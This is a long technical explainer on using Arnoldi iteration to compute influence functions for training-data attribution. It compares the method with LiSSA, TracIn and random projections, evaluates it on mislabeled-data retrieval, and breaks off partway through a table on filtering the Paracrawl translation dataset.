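# Arnoldi-based influence functions for training-data attribution

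## Influence functions and the cost of inverting the Hessian

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output of a machine-learning model. Developers use it to explain predictions and to find mislabeled or corrupted data in datasets too large to check by hand. Influence functions, one of the main methods, come from statistics, where researchers in the 1970s and 1980s used them to measure how much a single observation changed a fitted model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. The method requires inverting the Hessian, a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, replaced that inverse with a few vectors from Arnoldi iteration, a numerical procedure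 dating from 1951. They applied their method to models of up to 300 million parameters and to a dataset of 100 million examples.

### Removing one training example

We want to know how a training example x affects a model's prediction on another example z. The loss on z measures how badly the model does on z, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss over the training set small. The true influence of x on z is the loss on z after training without x, minus the loss on z after training with x, so it is positive when including x lowers the loss on z.

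Measuring the effect of each training example directly takes at least one retraining per example. In practice it takes far more, because the starting parameters and the order of the data vary randomly between runs, and the effect of a single example is small compared with that noise. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculated that a dataset of 50,000 examples would need millions of training runs to bring the standard deviation of each estimate below 0.1. They instead trained models on random 70% subsets of the data (4,000 models for a small image dataset and 2,000 for ImageNet) and, for each example, compared the models that had seen it with those that had not. Training that many models is impractical when even one training run takes a lot of compute.

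### From retraining to a formula

Influence functions estimate the outcome of retraining without actually retraining, using only the slopes and curvatures of the loss at the trained model. Θ denotes the trained values of the model's p parameters. The gradient ∇L(x) is a list of p numbers, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss on x changes as that parameter increases. The Hessian H is the p-by-p table of second derivatives of the average training loss. With a single parameter, it is the ordinary second derivative, which is large at the bottom of a narrow valley in the loss and close to zero where the loss is flat.

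With many parameters, the curvature differs by direction. An eigenvector of H is a direction that multiplication by H only rescales or reverses. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, which equals the curvature of the loss along that direction. H is symmetric, so it has p eigenvectors at right angles to one another that can serve as coordinate axes for the parameter space.

Schioppa and colleagues derive the influence formula in a short lemma that follows Koh and Liang's argument. Let the training set contain N examples. Retraining without x amounts to finding the shift δ in the parameters that minimizes the average loss minus x's share of it:

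L(all data | Θ + δ) − (1/N) L(x | Θ + δ)

Now approximate both terms near Θ. If training has converged, the average loss has zero slope at Θ, so its first contribution is the curvature term ½⟨δ, Hδ⟩, where the angle brackets stand for the inner product (multiply two lists entry by entry and add up). For x's share, keep the slope. The shift is of the order of 1/N, so both of these terms are of the order of 1/N², and everything dropped is smaller by another factor of N. Apart from constants, what remains is a quadratic function:

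Q(δ) = ½⟨δ, Hδ⟩ − (1/N)⟨∇L(x), δ⟩

Setting its derivative to zero gives Hδ = (1/N)∇L(x), and so

δ = (1/N) H⁻¹∇L(x)

Removing x therefore shifts the parameters by the inverse Hessian times the gradient at x, divided by N. The loss on z then changes by about the inner product of this shift with the gradient at z. Dropping the constant 1/N leaves the influence of x on z:

I(x, z) = ⟨∇L(z), H⁻¹∇L(x)⟩

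Koh and Liang write the same expression with a minus sign because they compute the effect of giving x slightly more weight, whereas Schioppa and colleagues compute the effect of removing it.

In the coordinates of the Hessian's eigenvectors, the formula becomes a sum over directions. Each direction contributes the component of ∇L(x) along it, times the component of ∇L(z), divided by the eigenvalue. Suppose both gradients have a component of 1 in a direction with eigenvalue 100 and also in one with eigenvalue 0.01. The steep direction adds 0.01 to the influence and the flat one adds 100. Moving the parameters along a flat direction barely changes the loss on the other training examples, so one example can move the parameters a long way. Dividing by the eigenvalue also means that small errors in small eigenvalues cause large errors in the influence.

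The derivation needs a loss with second derivatives, a model that has converged, and strict convexity around Θ, meaning that every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive. Neural networks usually violate the last two conditions because engineers stop training early, and the Hessian then tends to have eigenvalues that are negative or nearly zero. Koh and Liang therefore damped the Hessian by adding a small constant to every eigenvalue before inverting. On a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged, their predictions still had a correlation of 0.86 with the effects of retraining, which continued from the trained parameters.

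Influence functions did less well in later tests. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) used networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so an inaccurate inverse can't explain the errors. The rank correlation between influence estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 for a tiny network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and about 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units cut the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

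Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offer a more favorable reading. They split the mismatch into five parts and found that most of it came from three, none of them arithmetic errors: retraining starts from fresh parameters, damping holds the parameters near their old values, and retraining also continues a training run that had stopped before converging. They argue that influence functions closely approximate the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's parameters and its other predictions close to what they were. In place of the Hessian, they use the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the model's outputs. On this reading, influence functions remain useful for many purposes but are only a rough guide to what a fresh training run would produce.

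### A matrix too large to store

The Hessian of a model with p = 300 million parameters has 9 × 10¹⁶ entries, which would fill about 360 petabytes at four bytes each. Computing those entries from N training examples takes a number of operations proportional to Np². Inverting the matrix by standard methods takes a number proportional to p³, here around 10²⁵.

Multiplying the Hessian by a vector, however, takes little compute. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the p parameters move in the direction v. Automatic differentiation, the software that already computes gradients for training, can differentiate once more along that direction to compute Hv without forming the p-by-p Hessian. On a batch of b examples, this takes time proportional to b times p, as an ordinary gradient does. The methods that follow all use these Hessian-vector products.

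The influence formula needs H⁻¹v, though, and the cheap operation gives Hv. Koh and Liang bridged the gap with LiSSA, an algorithm that Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan had devised for training models in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (2016). It starts from u₀ = v and repeats

uᵣ = v + (I − H)uᵣ₋₁

where I is the identity matrix and each step estimates H from a small random sample of the data. The idea is the geometric series. For a number a between 0 and 2, the sum 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … equals 1/a, and the same holds for a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues all lie in that range. With a = 0.5 the running total goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and soon settles near 2. With a = 0.01 the answer is 100, and after a hundred steps the total has reached only about 64.

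LiSSA's basic weakness is that it converges slowly in flat directions, where the Hessian's eigenvalues are small. Large networks also have some very large eigenvalues, so the user must first scale the whole matrix down to keep the series from diverging, which makes the small eigenvalues even smaller. Stopping the series early therefore underestimates the flat directions' contribution to the inverse-Hessian-vector product. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, describe this effect as unintended damping.

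LiSSA requires the user to set the scaling factor, the number of steps and the batch size, usually without any signal that the result is right. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, showed that LiSSA can fail to converge even with a correct scaling factor if the batches are too small. They also showed how to choose all three settings from the largest eigenvalue and the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues), which largely solves the tuning problem, at least for the Gauss-Newton matrix. For Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters, they estimated a largest eigenvalue of about 5,600. With a damping constant of 5, their rule gives a scaling factor of 0.0002 and at least 2,000 steps. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, it gives 150 steps.

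A LiSSA run computes H⁻¹v for one vector v, and each new vector needs its own run. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that accurate results often take thousands of steps. Because H is symmetric, one can handle a single query z by computing H⁻¹∇L(z) once and taking its inner product with the gradient of every training example. But scoring each training example against itself, which is how one looks for bad data, requires a separate run per example. With 100 million examples and 1,000 steps each, that comes to 10¹¹ Hessian-vector products. Schioppa and colleagues use Arnoldi iteration to do the Hessian computation once and reuse the result for every example.

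### Earlier shortcuts

One way to shrink the problem is to treat most of the model as fixed and compute influence for only a few layers, usually the last ones. The choice of layers can badly distort the results. In their retraining experiments, Feldman and Zhang trained only a new final layer on top of a frozen ResNet-50 image classifier. This was 720 times faster than full retraining, but it found 38 memorized training examples instead of 18,099, which suggests that most of the memorization happens in the earlier layers. Their experiment didn't use an influence formula, but the same problem can arise with influence functions. Schioppa and colleagues found that retrieval of corrupted examples got markedly worse when they computed influence for only the last three decoder layers of a translation model.

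The other shortcut drops the Hessian altogether. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which follows the loss on z through training and credits x with whatever reduction occurs at the steps that used x. If each step uses a single example, these credits add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on z. For a small step the reduction is close to the step size times ⟨∇L(x), ∇L(z)⟩. Replaying every step is impractical, so the working version sums this product over a handful of saved checkpoints Θ₁, …, Θ_C, with ηᵢ the step size at checkpoint i:

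TracIn(x, z) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ⟨∇L(x), ∇L(z)⟩, with both gradients taken at Θᵢ

Schioppa and colleagues use a plain average instead of the step sizes, a simplification that made little difference in Garima and colleagues' own test.

TracIn doesn't require the model to have converged or the loss to be convex, and it handles duplicates better. If a dataset contains two copies of an image, deleting one changes almost nothing, so an estimate of the effect of removal is near zero for both, while TracIn gives credit to each. However, TracIn treats every direction in parameter space as equally curved. Its scores also depend on which checkpoints the user picks, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists as a limitation. Developers who publish a model often release only the final checkpoint.

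### Two kinds of test

Researchers cannot feasibly compute the true influence for large models, so they need another way to judge estimates. The older test uses self-influence, I(x, x), which is the influence of an example on the model's loss on that same example. Removing a typical example has little effect on this loss because the model can predict the example from the others. But the model can predict a wrong label only by having seen it, so mislabeled examples should have high self-influence. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 training emails, trained a spam filter, and simulated a person checking the emails in order of self-influence. This found the flipped labels faster than checking at random or in order of training loss.

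Two metrics, both given here as percentages, summarize such a ranking. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen mislabeled example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, so a random ranking scores 50. For each mislabeled example, precision is the share of examples ranked at or above it that are mislabeled, and average precision (AP) is the mean of these shares. A random ranking has an AP of roughly the percentage of mislabeled examples in the data.

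AP is a much stricter measure than AUC when bad labels are rare. Schioppa and colleagues corrupted 256 of 4,096 sentence pairs in their translation test. A ranking that put 256 clean pairs at the top and all the corrupted pairs directly below them would have an AUC of 93 but an AP of only 31.

The newer test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed in *TRAK* along with their own attribution method. They draw random subsets of the training set and retrain the model on each. For a given z, the attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs of the retrained models, averaged over many choices of z. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for an uninformative one. Estimating the LDS takes 100 to 500 retrained models,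 so it is practical only for models that take little compute to train.

These tests measure different abilities. Retrieving bad labels uses only each example's influence on itself, so a method can do well at it without estimating how one example affects another. Training loss alone, one of the baselines in the spam experiment, will flag many suspicious labels but has no bearing on any particular z. The LDS depends on cross-influences and tests them by removing large amounts of data, whereas the influence formula is derived from a tiny change of weight. Bae and colleagues point out that researchers turned to mislabeled data largely because influence estimates matched retraining so poorly, and that such an indirect test makes it hard to tell whether a better way of inverting the Hessian has improved anything. Schioppa and colleagues, writing two years before the LDS existed, relied on retrieving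 corrupted examples and on retraining models after filtering their data by self-influence.

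## How Arnoldi iteration produces influence scores

Computing k terms of the influence sum takes almost no work once k of the Hessian's eigenvectors and their eigenvalues are known. The hard part is finding those eigenvectors without storing the Hessian. Schioppa and colleagues build n basis vectors with n Hessian-vector products, diagonalize a small n-by-n matrix, and project gradients onto the k eigenvectors they keep.

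### Building the basis

The algorithm starts from a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian H, giving v, Hv, H²v and so on. Each multiplication scales v's component along an eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the components with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value grow fastest. For example, if a model has three parameters and a diagonal Hessian with entries 10, 1 and 0.1, the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes. If v is (1, 1, 1)/√3, its components are in the ratio 100 : 10 : 1 after one multiplication and 10,000 : 100 : 1 after two.

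The last vector of the sequence gives only the steepest direction. The Krylov subspace, which all the vectors span, also contains good approximations to the next-steepest directions. But the vectors soon become nearly parallel, and rounding errors then obscure the differences between them. To avoid this, Arnoldi iteration multiplies the latest basis vector by H at each step, subtracts the result's components along all the basis vectors so far, and rescales the remainder to length 1. It stores the sizes of the components, and of the remainder before rescaling, in a small matrix A.

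In the example, w₀ is the starting vector. The product Hw₀ has a component of 3.70 along w₀. Subtracting it leaves a remainder of length 4.47, which rescales to w₁ = (0.81, −0.35, −0.46). The product Hw₁ has components of 4.47 along w₀ and 6.76 along w₁. Two Hessian-vector products thus give

A = [[3.70, 4.47], [4.47, 6.76]]

(In the printed pseudocode the last step writes to an entry outside A's declared size, so programmers shouldn't copy its indices literally.)

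The two off-diagonal entries agree because H is symmetric. Symmetry also means that Hwᵢ has no component along any basis vector earlier than wᵢ₋₁, so in exact arithmetic each step needs at most two subtractions. Lanczos iteration makes only those two, and without rounding error it gives the same result as Arnoldi for any symmetric matrix. On a computer, rounding errors accumulate until the new vectors are no longer orthogonal to the old ones. Arnoldi guards against this by subtracting the components along every earlier vector, which requires keeping all of those vectors in memory.

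### Diagonalizing the small matrix

The matrix A describes how H acts inside the subspace, in the coordinates defined by the basis vectors. Schioppa and colleagues used n = 200 throughout, so their A has 40,000 entries, and standard software finds its eigenvalues almost instantly.

In the example, the eigenvalues are 9.96 and 0.51. The first is nearly right, and its eigenvector, converted back to parameter coordinates, is (0.998, 0.052, −0.043), close to the true (1, 0, 0). The second eigenvalue matches neither 1 nor 0.1 because its eigenvector mixes the two flatter directions. A third product would extend the basis to all three dimensions and make all three eigenvalues exact.

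In a model with 300 million parameters, 200 Hessian-vector products span only a tiny part of the parameter space. But the largest eigenvalues usually converge first, so they can be approximated by running many more iterations than the number of eigenvalues one wants. Schioppa and colleagues mostly kept between 10 and 100 eigenvalues out of 200. They checked the eigenvalues on a digit classifier with about 3,000 parameters, small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. Restricting the Hessian to a random subspace required a considerably larger k than Arnoldi to recover the top eigenvalues. This is because H moves vectors partly out of a random subspace, and the restriction discards that part. In a Krylov subspace, only the product of H with the last basis vector can fall partly outside the subspace.

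### Projecting the gradients

Write g₁, …, g_k for the kept eigenvectors, as directions in parameter space, and λ₁, …, λ_k for their eigenvalues. The estimated influence is

I(x, z) ≈ Σᵢ ⟨gᵢ, ∇L(x)⟩ ⟨gᵢ, ∇L(z)⟩ / λᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, k

*Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (Fisher, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a low-rank inverse that has the reciprocals 1/λᵢ for the first k eigenvalues and zeros for the rest, so the discarded directions contribute nothing to the score.

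If the gradient in the three-parameter model is (2, 1, 0) at x and (3, 1, 1) at z, the exact influence is 6/10 + 1/1 + 0 = 1.6. After two products, keeping only the top eigenvector gives 0.62, which is close to the 0.6 from the steepest direction but omits the 1.0 from the next one. Also keeping the second eigenvector, which has converged poorly, gives 2.46, which is too high by almost as much as 0.62 was too low. Raising k without raising n can therefore introduce new errors.

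The Hessian enters only through the eigenvectors and eigenvalues, which depend on neither x nor z, so the user can compute them once and cache them. Each example then reduces to k numbers, which the user can also store. For 100 million examples and k = 10, they take 4 GB. A query about a new z needs k projections of its gradient and a k-term sum per training example. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) call random projection the most popular way to scale attribution and name two remaining bottlenecks: storing the projected gradients of all training examples, and forming an inverse Hessian in the projected space. Using ten eigenvectors nearly eliminates both, but ten numbers also preserve much less of each gradient.

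Each projection ⟨gᵢ, ∇L(x)⟩ is the rate at which the loss on x changes as the parameters move in the direction gᵢ. Forward-mode differentiation computes this rate while evaluating the model, so it needs no backward pass and doesn't store a gradient of p numbers for each example. For the 300-million-parameter model, separate gradients for a batch of 512 examples would fill 614 GB. Because Arnoldi avoids storing them, Schioppa and colleagues could score 512 sentence pairs at a time in the translation experiment, compared with 64 for a baseline that backpropagated to a random selection of parameters.

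### Small batches and saddle points

Each Hessian-vector product in these runs used 512 training examples rather than the full dataset. Over 200 iterations, the products used at most 102,400 examples, or under 2% of the 6 million sentence pairs that trained the translation model. Fisher and colleagues describe the method as requiring full-dataset products, and the textbook version of Arnoldi uses a fixed matrix. If every product uses a fresh batch, the matrix changes slightly from step to step and A is no longer exactly symmetric.

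Schioppa and colleagues tested the shortcut on an 800,000-parameter digit classifier by repeating the run with full-dataset products. Retrieval of mislabeled images was almost identical. This is reassuring for small models, but the training set was only a tenth of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so a batch of 512 images was a sizable share of it. They raised the batch to 8,192 for the retrieval test on their largest vision model.

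That model, a Vision Transformer called ViT-L32, had converged to a saddle point after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled images. At a saddle point, the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others. Negative eigenvalues made up 7% of the total magnitude of the top 100 eigenvalues. The influence formula relies on the minimum of a quadratic function, which doesn't exist if the function curves downward in any direction. Because the formula divides by the eigenvalues, an example's self-influence also falls the more its gradient points along a direction with a negative eigenvalue, so an outlier could end up near the bottom of the ranking. The paper therefore used only the positive eigenvalues. This keeps the scores meaningful as a ranking, but the assumptions behind the formula still fail at a saddle point.

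### Running time

Computing the eigenvectors took 353 seconds for the 800,000-parameter digit classifier and 139 minutes for the translation Transformer. The full ViT-L32, with 300 million parameters, took 15 hours, or about four and a half minutes per iteration, on a single 4-core TPUv2, an early Google AI accelerator. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

Scoring is a separate step whose running time grows with the dataset and with k. With k = 10 and batches of 2,048, Schioppa and colleagues scored 2.2 million sentence pairs per hour on 16 TPUv2 cores. At that rate, 100 million pairs take about 45 hours, far longer than the Hessian computation. They chose k = 10 over k = 20 to reduce scoring time, after finding that doubling k did little to improve retrieval. The total time is still thousands of times less than LiSSA would need.

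### Memory and sketching

Memory limits the method sooner than time does. The basis for ViT-L32 consists of 200 vectors of 300 million numbers each, which take up 240 GB at four bytes per number. This did not fit in the accelerator's memory, so Schioppa and colleagues moved each new vector to the host computer's main memory. The basis can be discarded once the eigenvectors have been computed, and ten eigenvectors take up only 12 GB. Schioppa and colleagues also suggested keeping the basis short by restarting the iteration from a good intermediate vector, as numerical libraries commonly do. They left this for future work and warned that the restarted vectors might not stay orthogonal.

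Schioppa (2024), in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, shrinks the vectors instead. A sketch Φ is a random map that compresses a vector of p numbers to d numbers, where d is much smaller than p, and with high probability nearly preserves its length. The iteration replaces Hv with Φ(H(Φᵀv)), which expands a d-dimensional vector to full size, multiplies it by the Hessian and compresses the result, so it only needs to store vectors of length d. For GPT-2 Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, a basis of 1,000 full-size vectors would take 3 TB. If d is about a million, a basis of 1,000 compressed vectors takes about 4 GB.

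An ordinary random matrix would not work as the sketch because at this size it would take up about 3 petabytes. Schioppa instead builds Φ from operations that don't require storing a large matrix. The AFFD algorithm flips the signs of randomly chosen entries, mixes all the entries with a fast transform, multiplies each by a random number, mixes them again and keeps the first d. AFJL omits the second mixing, and QK uses a product of small random rotation matrices. Earlier sketches of this kind relied on memory look-ups, which are very slow on TPUs. AFFD is a modified version of the older Fastfood transform, and it took 0.13 seconds to sketch one gradient of the smaller GPT-2, while Fastfood took 8.7 seconds.

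In Schioppa's tests, the sketches' eigenvalue errors fell below 5% with d between 1,024 and 8,192, depending on the algorithm. With d = 8,192, inner products of AFJL-sketched gradients correlated at 0.98 with those of the full gradients. Single-layer gradients reached at most 0.90, and only 0.16 for the token embeddings, which is more evidence against computing influence for selected layers. However, Schioppa tested eigenvalues and gradient products separately, and did not evaluate influence scores, which divide one by the other.

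In the larger subspaces, negative eigenvalues, which indicate a saddle point, shrank relative to the positive ones during fine-tuning of GPT-2 Large and BART, a summarization model. They stayed substantial in the text classifier RoBERTa. Users of the Arnoldi method on language models are therefore likely to encounter them.

### Clustering a model's errors

The cached eigenvectors have uses beyond ranking single examples. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, divide each projection by the square root of its eigenvalue instead of by the eigenvalue itself:

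μ(x)ᵢ = ⟨gᵢ, ∇L(x)⟩ / √λᵢ

The influence of x on z is then the inner product of μ(x) and μ(z), called influence embeddings. (The square root requires positive eigenvalues.) If two test examples have similar embeddings, every training example must influence them similarly. InfEmbed applies K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to the embeddings of test examples to find groups of errors with a common cause in the training data. To look for that cause, the user adds up a group's embeddings and finds the training examples whose inner products with the sum are most negative, which are the ones that harm the group most.

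The InfEmbed experiments used 500 Arnoldi iterations and kept 100 dimensions. On a benchmark of 1,235 models with planted errors, InfEmbed identified the affected examples more precisely than the previous best method, Domino, in eight of nine settings. For underrepresented classes in natural images, precision rose from 0.40 to 0.65. On a second, synthetic benchmark, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for the best competitor, but its false discovery rate was 15%, twice the competitor's.

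One of the groups it found in ImageNet, a large image dataset, combined misclassified images of vine snakes and analog clocks. The most harmful training images all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. Wang and colleagues used only the last layers of the network, with 8.9 million parameters, so the experiment shows that the embeddings are useful more than it shows that the method can handle a whole large model.

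### Software

Google Research's *Jax Influence* is the original authors' code and includes one worked example, on MNIST. DEEL's *Arnoldi Influence Calculator*, for TensorFlow, lets the user set n and k directly. It can optionally make the small matrix symmetric before diagonalizing it, to correct asymmetry that small batches can cause. It scores individual examples but not groups.

According to *Influence Embeddings*, by the GitHub user adebayoj, the PyTorch interpretability library Captum now includes the Arnoldi version of InfEmbed, and a separate InfEmbed package has a faster version. But Captum's public reference for these methods, *Influential Examples*, covers only similarity measures and variants of TracIn, so users have to look for the Arnoldi code in the repository. Another library, pyDVL, offers stable implementations of influence functions alongside other ways of valuing data,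 according to its Ecosyste.ms entry.

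## Whether the largest eigenvalues are enough

Influence functions use the inverse Hessian, so each term of the influence sum is multiplied by the reciprocal of an eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 10 gives a multiplier of 0.1, while an eigenvalue of 0.1 gives a multiplier of 10. The Arnoldi method keeps the Hessian's largest eigenvalues, so it keeps the terms with the smallest multipliers and drops the terms with the largest.

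Keeping only the largest eigenvalues can reverse a ranking. Take the diagonal Hessian with entries 10, 1 and 0.1 again, and a query whose gradient is (1, 1, 1). A training example with gradient (1, 1, 1) has an influence of 0.1 + 1 + 10 = 11.1 on the query, and one with gradient (5, 0, 0) has an influence of 0.5. If we keep only the largest eigenvalue, the estimates are 0.1 and 0.5, so the second example looks five times as influential as the first. Keeping two eigenvalues restores the order, but the estimate for the first example is still only 1.1 instead of 11.1.

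The closest approximation to H⁻¹ with k eigenvectors keeps the smallest eigenvalues of H, whereas the Arnoldi method keeps the largest. The Arnoldi inverse's worst error on any unit vector is no smaller than that of a zero matrix, because both map the flattest direction to zero. But methods based on Hessian-vector products find the large eigenvalues first, and Schioppa and colleagues argue that the small ones matter less and are hard to estimate.

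### The case for dropping small eigenvalues

Their first argument concerns Q, the quadratic function whose minimum gives the parameter shift δ after removing an example. Let Qₖ be the version of Q that uses only the top k eigenvalues. Lemma 1 bounds the difference:

0 ≤ Q(δ) − Qₖ(δ) ≤ ½ |λₖ₊₁| ‖δ‖²

The lemma also shows that an error of size ε along the next eigenvector raises Q above its minimum by ½λₖ₊₁ε², so the same error raises Q less in a flat direction than in a steep one.

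That is true of an error of fixed size, but truncation makes larger errors in flatter directions. Let g be the component of ∇L(x) along a dropped eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The correct shift in that direction is g/(Nλ), and truncation replaces it with zero. Putting ε = g/(Nλ) into the lemma gives an error in Q of

½λ · (g/(Nλ))² = g²/(2N²λ)

The possible reduction in Q along a direction grows as its eigenvalue λ shrinks, unless g² shrinks at least as fast. For the gradient (1, 1, 1), the three directions contribute 0.05, 0.5 and 5 to the possible reduction (leaving out the factor 1/N²), so a shift along only the direction with the largest eigenvalue achieves less than 1% of the total. The inequality in Lemma 1 doesn't account for this because its proof compares only the curvature terms of Q and Qₖ, while truncation also removes the slope term in the dropped directions.

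The argument therefore holds only if gradients are small in flat directions. Schioppa and colleagues cite earlier work by Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, who observed that gradient updates tend to align with the top eigenspace during training, and proved it for a quadratic loss. If the alignment were strong, the largest eigenvalues would account for most of the influence. For example, if the gradients at x and z were both (10, 1, 0.1), the term for the top eigenvalue would contribute 10 of the total influence of 11.1. However, the cited finding is about training updates, which average the gradients of many examples, while the influence formula uses the gradients of single examples.

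The Fisher information matrix gives an estimate of how fast those gradient components shrink. In their 2025 paper on inverse-Hessian-vector products, Wang and colleagues note that this matrix equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for standard classification and regression losses. It is an average of products of gradient components, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions, so along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the average squared component g² is exactly λ. The average contribution to self-influence, g²/λ, is then 1 in every direction with curvature, and the ten steepest directions contribute no more than any other ten of these. This is only a rough guide, because real labels differ from the model's predictions and the Hessian differs from the Gauss-Newton matrix, but it suggests that single-example gradients shrink too slowly for the top eigenvalues to dominate.

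In language models, too, the gradient aligned only weakly with the top eigenvectors of the Hessian. Schioppa used the sketching method to track the Hessian while fine-tuning RoBERTa and GPT-2 Large on SNLI, a task with three answer classes, and BART on summarization. Studies of smaller networks had suggested that a classifier with K classes develops K − 1 outlying eigenvalues and that the gradient aligns with their eigenvectors. That would give two outliers on SNLI, but RoBERTa had six, counting every eigenvalue above 20% of the largest. The gradient's alignment with the outlying directions was 27% for RoBERTa, 35% for GPT-2 Large and 8% for BART. Keeping 100 eigenvectors would capture more of the gradient, but keeping very few looks hard to justify, especially for BART.

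Lemma 2 makes a separate argument, about noise. Suppose we want y = H⁻¹u, but our estimate of H contains a random error δH that averages zero and favors no direction. Along an eigenvector e with eigenvalue λ, the variance of the result is approximately

Var(⟨δH e, y⟩) / λ²

The variance for an eigenvalue of 0.1 is 10,000 times the variance for an eigenvalue of 10, which is a concern when each Hessian-vector product uses only 512 examples.

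But the true component of y along e is ⟨u, e⟩/λ, which also grows as λ shrinks, so the ratio of noise to signal depends on the gradient component ⟨u, e⟩ and not on the eigenvalue. Dropping flat directions loses little if gradients are small there, because those directions then contribute mostly noise. Otherwise, it discards signal that is proportionally no noisier than the signal the method keeps.

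The lemma is also a first-order approximation that holds only when the noise is small compared with the eigenvalue. In a nearly flat direction, the noise can exceed the eigenvalue and even flip its sign, so some protection is necessary, but damping is gentler than truncation. Adding 0.1 to every eigenvalue in the opening example changes the two influences from 11.1 and 0.5 to about 6.0 and 0.5 and preserves their order.

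Schioppa and colleagues also tried using the Hessian's smallest eigenvalues, which correspond to the largest eigenvalues of H⁻¹. They ran Arnoldi iteration on H⁻¹, with 50 LiSSA steps for each multiplication. On the 800,000-parameter digit classifier, this raised the AP for finding mislabeled images from 84.0 to 91.9 at k = 10. At k = 100 it brought no gain, since ordinary Arnoldi already reached about 93. They judged the approach uncompetitive, partly because it is 50 times slower.

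The result for k = 10, the setting used to score 100 million sentence pairs, nevertheless supports the objection. Truncation may do more harm than this result shows, because 50 LiSSA steps are too few to give the flattest directions their full weight.

### Tests against random projections

Most of the paper's accuracy tests compare Arnoldi with RandProj, a baseline that ignores curvature. RandProj multiplies each gradient by a k-by-p matrix of random numbers, scaled so that the inner product of two projected gradients equals, on average, that of the full gradients. Like Arnoldi, it runs in forward mode, so the two methods take the same time to score an example at equal k. RandProj's self-influence estimates the squared length of the gradient, with a random error of about 45% at k = 10 and about 32% at k = 20.

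The first test used the small digit classifier with about 3,000 parameters. Schioppa and colleagues randomly relabeled 20% of the training images, then trained the classifier for 500,000 steps with a penalty on large parameters to satisfy the assumptions behind influence functions. Arnoldi found the relabeled images better than RandProj did and kept improving as k increased. With a large enough k, it outperformed the exact Hessian, which they attribute to near-zero eigenvalues distorting the exact inverse. This result is the best evidence that dropping small eigenvalues can help. Damping would also have controlled those eigenvalues, without discarding any direction, but they did not compare the two remedies.

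The table below gives the AP of both methods for the larger models. The translation test used WMT17, a clean German–English dataset, with shuffled translations as the corrupted examples. The image test used the fine-tuned ViT-L32 on CIFAR-10.

| Test | Parameters used | k | Arnoldi | RandProj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT17 | all layers | 10 | 47.8 | 31.3 |
| WMT17 | all layers | 20 | 54.4 | 28.0 |
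| WMT17 | last 3 decoder layers | 10 | 28.1 | 23.5 |
| WMT17 | last 3 decoder layers | 20 | 28.5 | 25.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | top 10% | 10 | 64.4 | 62.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | top 10% | 20 | 61.3 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | top 20% | 10 | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | top 20% | 20 | 59.4 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | full model | 10 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | full model | 20 | 57.4 | 59.2 |

Arnoldi clearly outperforms RandProj on WMT17 when it uses the whole model. Random error in RandProj is unlikely to explain the gap, because doubling k should have reduced that error, but RandProj's AP fell slightly. Arnoldi gained 6.6 points of AP from the same change, so eigenvectors beyond the first ten were also useful. With only the last three decoder layers, Arnoldi's advantage almost disappears.

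On CIFAR-10, Arnoldi is ahead in only two of the six settings, and one of those leads is 0.8 points, close to the standard deviation of 0.7. Schioppa and colleagues nonetheless write that "Arnoldi wins, but the gap to RandProj is small". They may mean the highest single score, 64.4, which is Arnoldi's. The AAAI version keeps the sentence but has no appendix, so its readers cannot see the scores. A fairer summary is that the methods performed about equally. Schioppa and colleagues themselves suggest that curvature may be unnecessary for this model and benchmark.

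### Cleaning a web-scale dataset

The most practical test used Paracrawl, 100 million German–English sentence pairs collected from the web. Many of the pairs are in the wrong language, badly aligned or not translations at all. Schioppa and colleagues used a model trained on WMT17 to compute the self-influence of every pair, then trained a new translation model on the pairs with the lowest scores. They measured its quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations.

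| Training data | Share kept | BLEU after 10,000 steps | BLEU after 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 9.9 | 17.8 |
| Simple rules | 14% | 11.7 | 22.6 |
| RandProj | 10% | 21.3 | 28.6 |
| Arnoldi | 10% | 25.0 | 30.8 |
| RandProj | 5% | 18.7 | 27.9 |
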